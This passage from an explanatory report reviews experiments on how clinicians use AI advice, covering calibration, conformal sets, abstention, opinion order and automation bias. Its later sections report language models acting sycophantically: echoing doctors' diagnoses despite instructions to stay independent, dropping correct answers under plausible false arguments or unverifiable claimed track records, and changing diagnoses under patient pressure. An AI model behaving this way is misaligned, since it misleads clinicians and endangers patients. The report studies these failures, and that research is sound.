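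That is a large rise in uptake, but it does not show that the radiologists had become better at telling good flags from bad. The evidence on their overrides is also hard to interpret. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the system had not flagged, the radiologist and the system agreed that there was no clot on 54 percent of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots.

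### Why a calibrated probability can mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that perfect calibration may not be enough for good decisions, even when the user is sensible and well informed. A system is perfectly calibrated when its stated probabilities exactly match observed frequencies. They count a user as sensible if higher confidence, whether the system's or the user's own, never makes the user less willing to act.

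In an invented example of how such a user can go wrong, a system estimates the risk of a heart condition from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The doctor sees both the recording and the patient.

| | System shows 40% | System shows 60% | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Doctor worried** | 16 of 20 ill (80%) | 52 of 80 ill (65%) | 68 of 100 ill |
| **Doctor not worried** | 24 of 80 ill (30%) | 8 of 20 ill (40%) | 32 of 100 ill |
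| **All patients** | 40 of 100 ill | 60 of 100 ill | |

The system is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's worry is also a good sign of illness. When the system shows 60 percent, the doctor is usually worried about the same odd recording. When it shows 40 percent, the recording looks fairly normal, so a worried doctor must have noticed something else, such as gray skin, which in this example is a stronger sign of illness than the odd recording.

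Suppose the treatment is so dangerous that it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 70 percent. The best policy is to treat the 20 patients in the top left cell and nobody else. A sensible user would never find this policy, because anyone who treats a worrying patient at 40 percent will also treat one at 60 percent. The system's number is right on average, but among the patients the doctor is worried about, a higher number goes with a lower risk.

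Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further condition, which they call alignment. Let b be the system's confidence and h the user's. Then

P(ill | b, h) ≤ P(ill | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′

If neither the user's confidence nor the system's goes down, the true risk must not go down either. They prove that when this holds, a sensible user can reach the best policy. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the system separately at each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the screen would then show 80, 65, 40 or 30 percent, depending on the cell. The system would have to record the doctor's opinion before showing a number. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also makes the best policy faster to learn.

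The only direct test of the idea is a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez. Each of 703 people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn at random. They then saw a system's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated system, but the researchers chose which cards people saw in order to vary the alignment. In the worst-aligned group, people tended to see too few red cards when red was more likely than the system's probability implied, and too many when it was less likely.

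When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the groups had also seen different cards, not just different numbers from the system. In a cleaner comparison, a fourth group saw the same cards as the worst-aligned group, but with numbers the researchers had adjusted to improve alignment. The adjustment raised the rate of best guesses by only about two points. It removed just part of the misalignment, and a fuller adjustment might do more, but the measured benefit of changing the display is small so far.

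### Words and ranges

A verbal hedge is the easiest display to read and the least precise. Agarwal and colleagues' answer form used labels common in radiology reports, and "very unlikely" covered everything from 10 percent to just under 30. The radiologist in the shadow example could raise the estimate from 10 to 17 percent and still choose "very unlikely". If a further test is worth doing above 20 percent, the treating doctor can't tell from that label whether to order it.

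Hedges can still make people more careful. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which a system's first-person expressions of uncertainty could reduce overreliance when people were looking up information. Those people were in a different position from a doctor who already has a firm opinion, and a hedge would not be an improvement if it made people ignore good and bad advice equally.

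A range shows how well supported an estimate is. If 10 of 50 similar patients had a complication, the estimated risk is 20 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 11 to 33 percent. If 1,000 of 5,000 had it, the estimate is the same but the range is 19 to 21 percent. A doctor who has to decide immediately might make the same choice in both cases, but the wider range is a reason to look for more information if there is time.

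The experiments with radiologists and card players did not include ranges, so they don't show how ranges affect decisions. A related experiment suggests that a visible spread of opinion can be hard to use. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on tasks such as predicting a stranger's income. When the advisers disagreed widely, people became confused and relied on the advice less appropriately. But each adviser also gave its own explanation, so a single line with a range might be less confusing.

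### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction is a method for producing a list of answers that includes the recorded one at a chosen rate, such as 80 percent of the time. It can be added to almost any model. A small example has a model for the cause of breathlessness and nine earlier patients, whom the model did not train on and whose diagnoses are on record. For each patient, somebody looks up the probability that the model had given to the recorded diagnosis:

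0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10

For 80 percent coverage with nine patients, the cutoff is the second-lowest value, 0.25. For a new patient, the model gives pneumonia 0.50, heart failure 0.30, chronic lung disease 0.15 and a blood clot 0.05. The set contains every diagnosis at or above the cutoff, so the screen shows pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee comes from ranking the probabilities. If the new patient is like the other nine, the probability the model gives the new patient's diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all ten. The set misses the diagnosis only if that probability is among the two lowest, which happens 2 times in 10. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

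The 95 percent guarantee applies to all patients taken together. A system could meet it by listing the correct disease for 93 of 95 patients with common diseases and only 2 of 5 with a rare one, even though its list would then be wrong for most patients with the rare disease. The guarantee is easy to misread as a probability for each patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95 percent set containing diseases B and D as meaning that the patient has one of them with 95 percent probability, which is not strictly correct.

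A stricter guarantee about the worst errors needs more data than hospitals often have. To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate in severe cases is below 5 percent, a system must handle at least 59 such cases without an error. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes at least 299. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested several such claims at once, which requires still more cases. It certified an overall 5 percent limit for a COVID-19 dataset and a skin-lesion dataset, but could not certify a 1 percent limit in any of its three imaging settings.

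Sets of possible labels keep alternatives in view. In the cancer-classification tests in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set contained the correct label in 79.7 percent of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. One set left a tumor's status on a marker open, which suggested another laboratory test before treatment. These results cover only what the sets contained, and a doctor still has to choose from them.

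Some evidence suggests that lists help people choose. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal sets with no help and with fixed-length lists that included the right answer equally often, and found that the conformal sets improved people's decisions. A likely reason is that their length indicates how hard each case is, with longer lists for harder cases. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites another experiment in which sets led to more accurate decisions than single answers did.

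It is less clear what an expert should do with a set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set does not determine the best decision. In the breathlessness example, the doctor sees two diagnoses but not their probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and that difference could decide which treatment to start. A set also gives no reason to choose an answer outside it. If the doctor correctly suspects a blood clot and the set omits it, the set contradicts the doctor and carries a guarantee. There is a real danger that the doctor will defer to it, since physicians in the sepsis experiment were drawn to poor treatments that appeared on a list of options.

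### Giving no advice

Abstention, or withholding the system's advice, seems safest because advice that nobody sees should not mislead anyone. Many simulations of abstention assume that people then decide as they would have without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

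Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with an AI system. Three of those six had at least one condition for which the system's prediction was likely to mislead. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the screen hid the predictions that were likely to mislead and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below are for the conditions where the prediction was likely to mislead.

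| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct treatment decisions** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Needed treatments missed** | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **Unneeded treatments given** | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Another possible reason is that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily. Jabbour and colleagues note that for acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be worse than an unneeded one.

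The real effect could be worse than these figures, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. About 89 percent of the hidden predictions were wrong, and no hospital could identify wrong predictions that accurately. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may explain the difference, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

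A working system needs a way to choose which predictions to hide. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that medical language models can diagnose well and still abstain at the wrong times. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the auditor, to predict when the first was likely to be wrong or uncertain. They used emergency-department records from Nashville and Boston. The first model predicted either a combined outcome of death or transfer to intensive care, or a return to the emergency department within 30 days.

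When the first model was better than the clinicians, using it with an auditor beat the clinicians' own decisions without making the results less fair across groups. But no clinician took part; the researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from records and used rules to simulate how they would respond to the model. The simulated clinicians always accepted warnings about certain patients, such as the elderly, and 20 percent of other warnings. If the auditor hid a prediction, they kept their original decision. Jabbour and colleagues found that real clinicians do not behave that way, so the simulation probably makes hiding predictions look better than it would be.

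### Who welcomes silence

Abstention also affects how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. One group received advice every time. For the other group, the system gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions among the middle four. The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

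Among the 30 percent of people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 38.2 percent with constant advice and 53.3 percent with abstention. Among the others, acceptance was 73.4 percent with constant advice and 68.1 percent with abstention, a difference that could be due to chance. The contrast between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.016). Actual accuracy did not predict who responded well to abstention, so the response depended on how expert people felt.

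Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from accepting fewer corrections over time. When they started with a wrong answer, those who always received advice accepted the system's correction 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. Among those whose system sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 61 to 67 percent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing every recommendation, and the self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the system sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

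The constant advice was also more annoying than it needed to be. When the other group received no advice, this group was advised to switch to a different option, even if the person had already picked an equally good one. Experts may well stop paying attention to a tool that interrupts them with such suggestions. However, frequent disagreement did not predict lower acceptance afterward, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

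All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The instructions also told people that the system would give advice when it was likely to be useful, but the system withheld advice at random. Experienced doctors might also become more receptive to a system that sometimes withholds advice. If it withheld advice at the wrong times, they would then accept more bad advice too.

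### Agreement that carries no information

Some systems show how their parts reached a conclusion, and people can take agreement between the parts as a sign of confidence. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, agreement between the assessment of the photographs and the assessment of the specifications was no evidence of accuracy. Yet people who could see the two agree followed correct advice 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent for people who could not, and overrode wrong advice 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent. Seeing the two conflict hardly changed how often people overrode wrong advice (46.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.2 percent).

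Both assessments in the experiment came from the same language model, which could easily make the same mistake twice, so their agreement was weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement might be in a real system. Tsuchiya and Baba's panels had a similar weakness, because all the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases. People relied too much on those panels when the advisers largely agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to go along.

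Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what a conflict means for reliability. That would avoid the false reassurance, but nobody has yet tested whether people would use the warning. It also would not help when every part of the system has learned the same error from the same records, because the assessments would then agree.

### Perfect calibration to a flawed record

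A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the recorded outcome occurs. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez write this as P(Y = 1 | the system shows b) = b, where b is the probability shown and Y is the label, or recorded outcome. If the label is a poor proxy for the patients' actual condition, the equation can hold exactly even when every probability shown is wrong about that condition.

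In a hypothetical hospital, delirium, a sudden confusion that can signal serious illness, affects 20 percent of older patients. Staff record 90 percent of cases among patients who speak their language, but only 40 percent among patients who need an interpreter, because confused speech is harder to notice through one. A model is trained on 10,000 patients from each group.

| | Speak the staff's language | Need an interpreter |
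| --- | --- | --- |
| **Patients with delirium** | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| **Recorded cases** | 1,800 | 800 |
| **Risk the system shows** | 18% | 8% |
| **95 percent range** | 17.2% to 18.8% | 7.5% to 8.5% |

The system is perfectly calibrated to the records and its ranges are narrow, but both ranges exclude the true figure of 20 percent. A nurse who gave the two groups equal priority would be right, and the system's estimates would contradict the nurse with apparent near certainty. A hundred times as many records would narrow the second range to within a tenth of a percentage point of 8 percent, and it would still exclude the true figure.

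The other displays fail in the same way. For patients who need an interpreter, a conformal set with 90 percent coverage would contain only "no delirium", which matches 92 percent of the records but is true of only 80 percent of the patients. A system that abstains when its confidence is below 90 percent would report no delirium with high confidence for these patients and give no advice about the other group. An auditor model would count 8 percent of "no delirium" predictions as errors for patients who need an interpreter and 18 percent for the other group, so it would let through the predictions for the group with less accurate records. Alignment would not help either, because it is defined using the same label.

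The example involves three kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the case remains even if every number is right, because 20 in 100 similar patients have delirium and the chart does not show whether this patient is one of them. Uncertainty about the model is the chance that a different sample of patients or another round of training would have given a different number. Uncertainty about the data's meaning is doubt about whether "recorded delirium" is a good guide to actual delirium. More records of the same kind reduce only the uncertainty about the model.

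| Display | The case | The model | The data's meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Probability** | Yes | No | No |
| **Verbal hedge** | Roughly | Roughly, and mixed with the case | Only if someone writes it in |
| **Range around a probability** | Yes, through its midpoint | Yes, through its width | No |
| **Conformal set** | Yes, through its length | Mixed with the case | No |
| **Abstention** | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | No |
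| **Agreement between parts** | No | Partly, if the parts are independent | No |

A practitioner who dismisses a narrow range may therefore be making a reasonable point about the records, and nothing on the screen can show whether the practitioner is right. To find out, the hospital needs a measurement that does not depend on the usual records. It could randomly pick 100 patients who need an interpreter and have a specialist examine each one with the interpreter present. If the true rate were 8 percent, the chance of finding 20 or more cases would be less than 1 in 5,000, so 100 careful examinations could overturn a figure based on 10,000 records. The patients have to be chosen at random because examining only patients whom staff already suspect of having the condition would bring back the selective-labels problem.

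Agarwal and colleagues did something similar when they had five specialists read every X-ray instead of relying on whichever tests doctors had ordered. They say explicitly that this standard reflects expert opinion, not the truth. Their findings hardly changed when they defined the standard in other ways, but each version still relied on radiologists' judgments. If the specialists made the same mistake, a radiologist or AI system that avoided it would have been marked wrong.

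## Diagnostic assistants: who speaks first and who gives way

The systems described so far produce a score, a label or a recommended treatment. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also discuss a case in ordinary prose, so a doctor can type in a diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. The order of the two opinions matters because a doctor who sees the model's answer first may lean toward it, and a model that receives the doctor's answer first may repeat it.

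### A trial of both orders

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders in a randomized trial with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

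In one group, a customized version of GPT-4 analyzed the case before the doctor answered. In the other, doctors first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system gave its own analysis, followed by a table showing where the two sets of diagnoses agreed and differed, with a short critique of each. Doctors in the AI-first group could ask for the same table. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where each came from.

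| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| **Doctors without AI** | 75% |
| **AI second** | 82% |
| **AI first** | 85% |
| **AI alone** | 87% |

The first row comes from the answers doctors in the AI-second group gave before consulting the system. The abstract's figure of 90 percent for the AI alone seems to be the median.

Both groups did significantly better than doctors without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

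The system alone scored 12 points higher than the doctors alone, so anything that moved doctors toward its answers would tend to raise their scores. If the system were worse than its users, the same influence would lower their scores, so this result isn't a general argument for letting the AI go first.

The trial also can't show whether the table of agreements and disagreements helped, because no group used the system without it, though the system left it out in 10 percent of the AI-second cases. In the 2026 version of *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues attribute the improvement to the customized design, since an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. But 32 percent of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used such software, compared with 8 percent in this one, and practice may account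 for some of the difference.

### A second opinion that has seen the first

The customized system was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. While running the sessions, the researchers noticed that it did not seem to be doing this, so they checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group. They counted how often all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the system's supposedly independent list of five. This happened in 48 percent of cases when the system came second and had received the doctor's answers, and in 3 percent when it came first.

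The AI-first doctors had not written answers before seeing the system's, so the researchers compared its lists with the answers of doctors in the other group who had worked on the same cases. The 3 percent is therefore how often a doctor and the system would produce such an overlap without any contact. The sample is small, and the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the transcripts, but the gap between 14 cases in 29 and 1 in 29 is far too large to put down to chance. The pattern was weaker for next steps, with complete overlap in 52 percent of cases when the AI came second and 24 percent when it came first.

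A list of five that includes all three of the doctor's diagnoses has room for only two new ones. The overlap is also weaker evidence that the doctor is right when the model has seen the doctor's diagnoses. In a hypothetical example, a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly. A model that has not seen the doctor's diagnoses agrees with 60 of the 70 correct ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. A second model is identical, except that it sees each diagnosis and repeats it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It therefore agrees with 65 of the correct diagnoses and 18 of the wrong ones. When the second model agrees with the doctor, the doctor is right 78% of the time, compared with 91% for the first model.

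| | Agrees when the doctor is right | Agrees when the doctor is wrong | Chance that the doctor is right, given agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Model has not seen the diagnosis** | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 91% |
| **Model has seen it** | 65 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 78% |

Agreement with the first model should raise the doctor's confidence from 70 to 91 percent. Agreement with the second should raise it only to 78, because the second model is often repeating the doctor's own opinion. It disagrees with only 12 of the 30 wrong diagnoses, compared with 24 for the first. A doctor who doesn't know which kind of model is in use will be overconfident when it agrees with a wrong diagnosis.

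Telling the system to be independent did not work, so the safer method is to run it on the case alone and save its answer before giving it the doctor's. This protects independence only partly. In this trial the researchers wrote the case descriptions, but in a hospital the doctor often would, and a doctor who suspects a blood clot will tend to include the findings that suggest one.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, summarizes a 2026 experiment in which almost 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI system. The doctors' accuracy held steady on the whole, even when the system gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. But they deferred to the system more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if the suggestion came with an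 explanation. The summary gives no figures for this effect.

Software can hide the doctor's opinion from the model for as long as necessary, but a doctor who has seen the model's opinion cannot forget it. If the aim is two independent opinions, both should be recorded before the doctor sees the model's or the model is given the doctor's. This takes some time, although in Everett and colleagues' trial the AI-second group took only about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance.

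### When doctors follow wrong advice

In the trial that tested both orders, doctors in the AI-second group improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases after seeing the system's answers, and made them worse in 12. Other researchers have deliberately inserted errors to see how often doctors catch them.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the researchers recruited them in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors worked on six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with serious mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic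 reasoning.

Training in AI literacy evidently did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without advice. Doctors who spotted and ignored every error would still have lacked the help the other group received, and would probably have scored lower for that reason alone. The gap in scores therefore reflects both automation bias and the loss of useful advice.

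*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 doctors trained in AI judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

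This is one of the more encouraging results for displays of uncertainty, and it probably depends on the cue being specific to each case. A doctor can't use a warning that the system is right 90 percent of the time to work out which recommendation to doubt. But the researchers planted the errors, and planted errors may be easy to catch with other models. When a model makes a mistake that nobody planted, other models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light would then be green despite the mistake.

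Citations are another popular safeguard. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The 46 doctors in the study answered each multiple-choice question alone, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

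Whether the doctor gave way depended largely on whether the doctor thought a source supported the system. When the doctor was wrong and the system right, the doctor switched in 77 percent of cases with a supporting source and 34 percent without one. When the doctor was right and the system wrong, the doctor held firm in 23 of 25 cases without a supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 with one.

The doctors had good reason to trust a supporting source, even though the 8 in 23 looks alarming. The system was right 93 percent of the time when most of the doctors who rated its sources found at least one that supported its answer, and 66 percent of the time otherwise. But the doctors themselves decided what counted as support, after seeing the answer, and a doctor who was already starting to agree with the system may have been more willing to count a passage as support. The experiment therefore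 cannot separate the effect of the source from the effect of being persuaded.

Clinicians sometimes accept AI recommendations they doubt. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine doctors each reviewed 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations, slightly more than half of which were wrong. The participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16 percent of the correct ones. Trust ratings, which the Dutch police experiment relied on, are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

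### Professors and residents

In a study of ear disease, senior doctors rejected more of an AI system's advice than junior doctors did. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors at a hospital in Seoul to diagnose 100 photographs of the eardrum. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same photographs again with the AI system's answers on the screen, but no explanation or confidence score. The system was an image classifier, not a language model, and it was right about the main diagnosis for 95 of the 100 images.

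The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 of 1,300 readings. In 79 percent of these, their second diagnosis matched the system's, which Yi and colleagues count as accepting the recommendation.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct without the system** | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| **Contrary recommendations accepted** | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
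| **Correct after accepting** | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| **Correct after rejecting** | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| **Correct with the system** | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The professors started out well ahead and finished behind the senior residents. The system was wrong about five images. Professors made 15 readings of those images and each group of residents made 25. The professors reached the right diagnosis in 11 of their 15 readings, the senior residents in at least 14 of 25 and the junior residents in at least 8 of 25, so the professors were the best at catching bad advice. But they also rejected more than a fifth of the good advice that contradicted them, compared with less than a tenth for the senior residents. Because the system gave far more good advice than bad, the professors' caution lowered their scores.

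All this rests on three professors and five images. Some changes also had nothing to do with the system, since in 33 readings a doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis that the system had agreed with. The doctors took a median of three seconds per image. The researchers had also left out every image on which their two reference specialists disagreed, and a professor's judgment might have been most valuable on those harder images.

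Experience gave less protection against wrong AI advice in a study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) compared the diagnoses 22 specialists made from 96 videos with and without an AI system. When the system was right and a doctor's unaided diagnosis was wrong, the four experts corrected themselves in 16 of 57 cases (28 percent) and the other doctors in 70 of 183 (38 percent). When the system was wrong and the unaided diagnosis was right, the experts kept the right answer in 13 of 18 cases and the others in 37 of 52, both just over 70 percent. The experts seem to have been no better than the others at resisting bad advice and less likely to accept good advice, although the difference in accepting good advice could be chance.

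Doctors in that study erred far more often by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. In 16 percent of all decisions, a doctor gave a wrong diagnosis although the system had the right one. In only 2 percent, a doctor dropped a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one. When asked afterward why they had disregarded the system, the doctors often had no specific reason and said that it "did not feel right."

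Bad advice can do far more harm when people have learned to trust its source. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience only partly protected the radiologists from these errors. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

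### What cardiologists say they would do

Doctors in these experiments could only accept or reject the advice, but in a clinic they can usually investigate further. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted their diagnosis of coronary artery disease. The most common answer was to order more tests. Others would consult a colleague or recheck the patient's records, and only a few would do nothing.

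The cardiologists also stated how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69 percent if they had found disease and the AI had not, and 65 percent if the AI had found disease and they had not. In the first situation, the required confidence was about eight percentage points higher for each additional point of faith in AI tools on a five-point scale.

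The 65 percent figure is hard to take literally. A doctor who is 65 percent sure that a patient has no coronary disease thinks there is a 35 percent chance that the patient does, which would justify another test even without an AI. The respondents may have understood confidence as a general feeling of assurance. The disagreements were also hypothetical, and doctors who say they would investigate may not do so at the end of a busy clinic.

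The same paper shows how often such disagreements arise. In a trial of EchoGo Pro, which checks ultrasound images of the heart under stress for coronary disease, the system rejected 222 of 854 scans because of poor image quality. It agreed with the cardiologist on 512 and disagreed on 113. In 77 of the disagreements only the cardiologist found disease, and in 36 only the system did. The paper does not report who was right. Disagreement was more common among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. The system uses only the images, while the cardiologist also knows the patient's history, so some of the disagreements may be further cases of Meehl's broken leg.

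Investigating every disagreement would not be a sensible policy, because tests cost money and can harm patients. Mahdavi and colleagues calculate that a 1 percent rise in false positives across the 61,000 such scans done in Britain each year would lead to about 610 unnecessary investigations, costing roughly £1.4 million. That figure leaves out the risk to patients from invasive tests.

### When the model gives way

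A language model may drop its diagnosis when a doctor objects, and sometimes it should. In Everett and colleagues' trial, one doctor pointed out that the system had said a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The system was right to concede, because the doctor had cited a fact that anyone could check. But giving up a correct answer merely because somebody important disagrees is a problem that researchers call sycophancy.

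OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, says models should not change their position solely to agree with the user, and should express uncertainty where it matters to what the user will do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should disagree with experts when they have good reason, tell people things they may not want to hear, and convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. These aims are difficult to apply when a doctor objects, because a specialist's opinion is itself some evidence about the diagnosis.

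Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases and added a clinician's answer to measure how much weight the models gave it. When that answer differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to it 3.5 percent of the time if it came from a medical student and 14.4 percent of the time if it came from a specialist. The figures for GPT-4o were similar, while Qwen3.7-plus changed less. These rates include switches from wrong answers to right ones, so they do not measure harm.

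A claimed track record had a larger effect. The researchers told the models how often the doctor had been right in nine earlier cases, which the models never saw. The table shows how often each model then changed its answer.

| | Right answer to wrong: no record given | Right to wrong: doctor right 9 times in 9 | Wrong answer to right: no record given | Wrong to right: doctor right 9 times in 9 |
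| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-4o** | 3.1% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 59.1% |
| **Qwen3.7-plus** | 3.1% | 4.8% | 29.9% | 32.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 1.6% | 11.1% | 32.2% | 69.5% |

Most of this deference looks reasonable. Claude Sonnet 5 answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly without help. Suppose a doctor with a perfect record is right about 80 percent of new cases, whether or not the model is. In 100 cases, the doctor would be right and the model wrong in about 15, and the model would be right and the doctor wrong in about 16. At the measured rates, the model would correct about 11 of those 15 errors and abandon 2 of those 16 right answers. Doctors and models probably struggle with many of the same cases, which would reduce the gain, but a model that never changed its answer would still do worse. The danger is that the model cannot check the record, so a confident doctor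 who invented one would have as much influence as a doctor who had earned it.

GPT-4o also gave too much weight to other cues, such as the doctor's country. It switched to the answer of a doctor from the United States 6.4 percent of the time and to the same answer from a doctor in Cameroon 4.3 percent of the time.

Arguments had the strongest effect, both helpful and harmful. When GPT-4o was wrong and a medical student gave the right answer with a sound explanation, it switched 58 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a specialist who gave no reasons. A good colleague would also give more weight to reasons than to rank. But when the researchers wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers, models switched away from about 30 percent of their correct answers. This figure may be the most relevant to real disagreements, because a doctor who is sincerely mistaken will usually have a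 plausible argument too.

The model's stated confidence is little help in spotting its wrong answers. After GPT-4o heard from a senior hospital doctor who gave no reasons, its stated confidence averaged 91 percent for right answers and 89 percent for wrong ones. When the doctor gave a sound explanation, the gap widened to more than 11 points.

Models can also change a diagnosis when no one has proposed an alternative. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested them in conversations with patients instead of doctors. The models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7 percent of conversations, and almost half of those changes were to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. Patients who simply disagreed changed the model's answer more often than most patients who proposed an alternative. Some of the patients' beliefs were correct, so not every change was an error, but disagreement alone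 contains no medical information and should rarely change a diagnosis.

### What makes models hold firm

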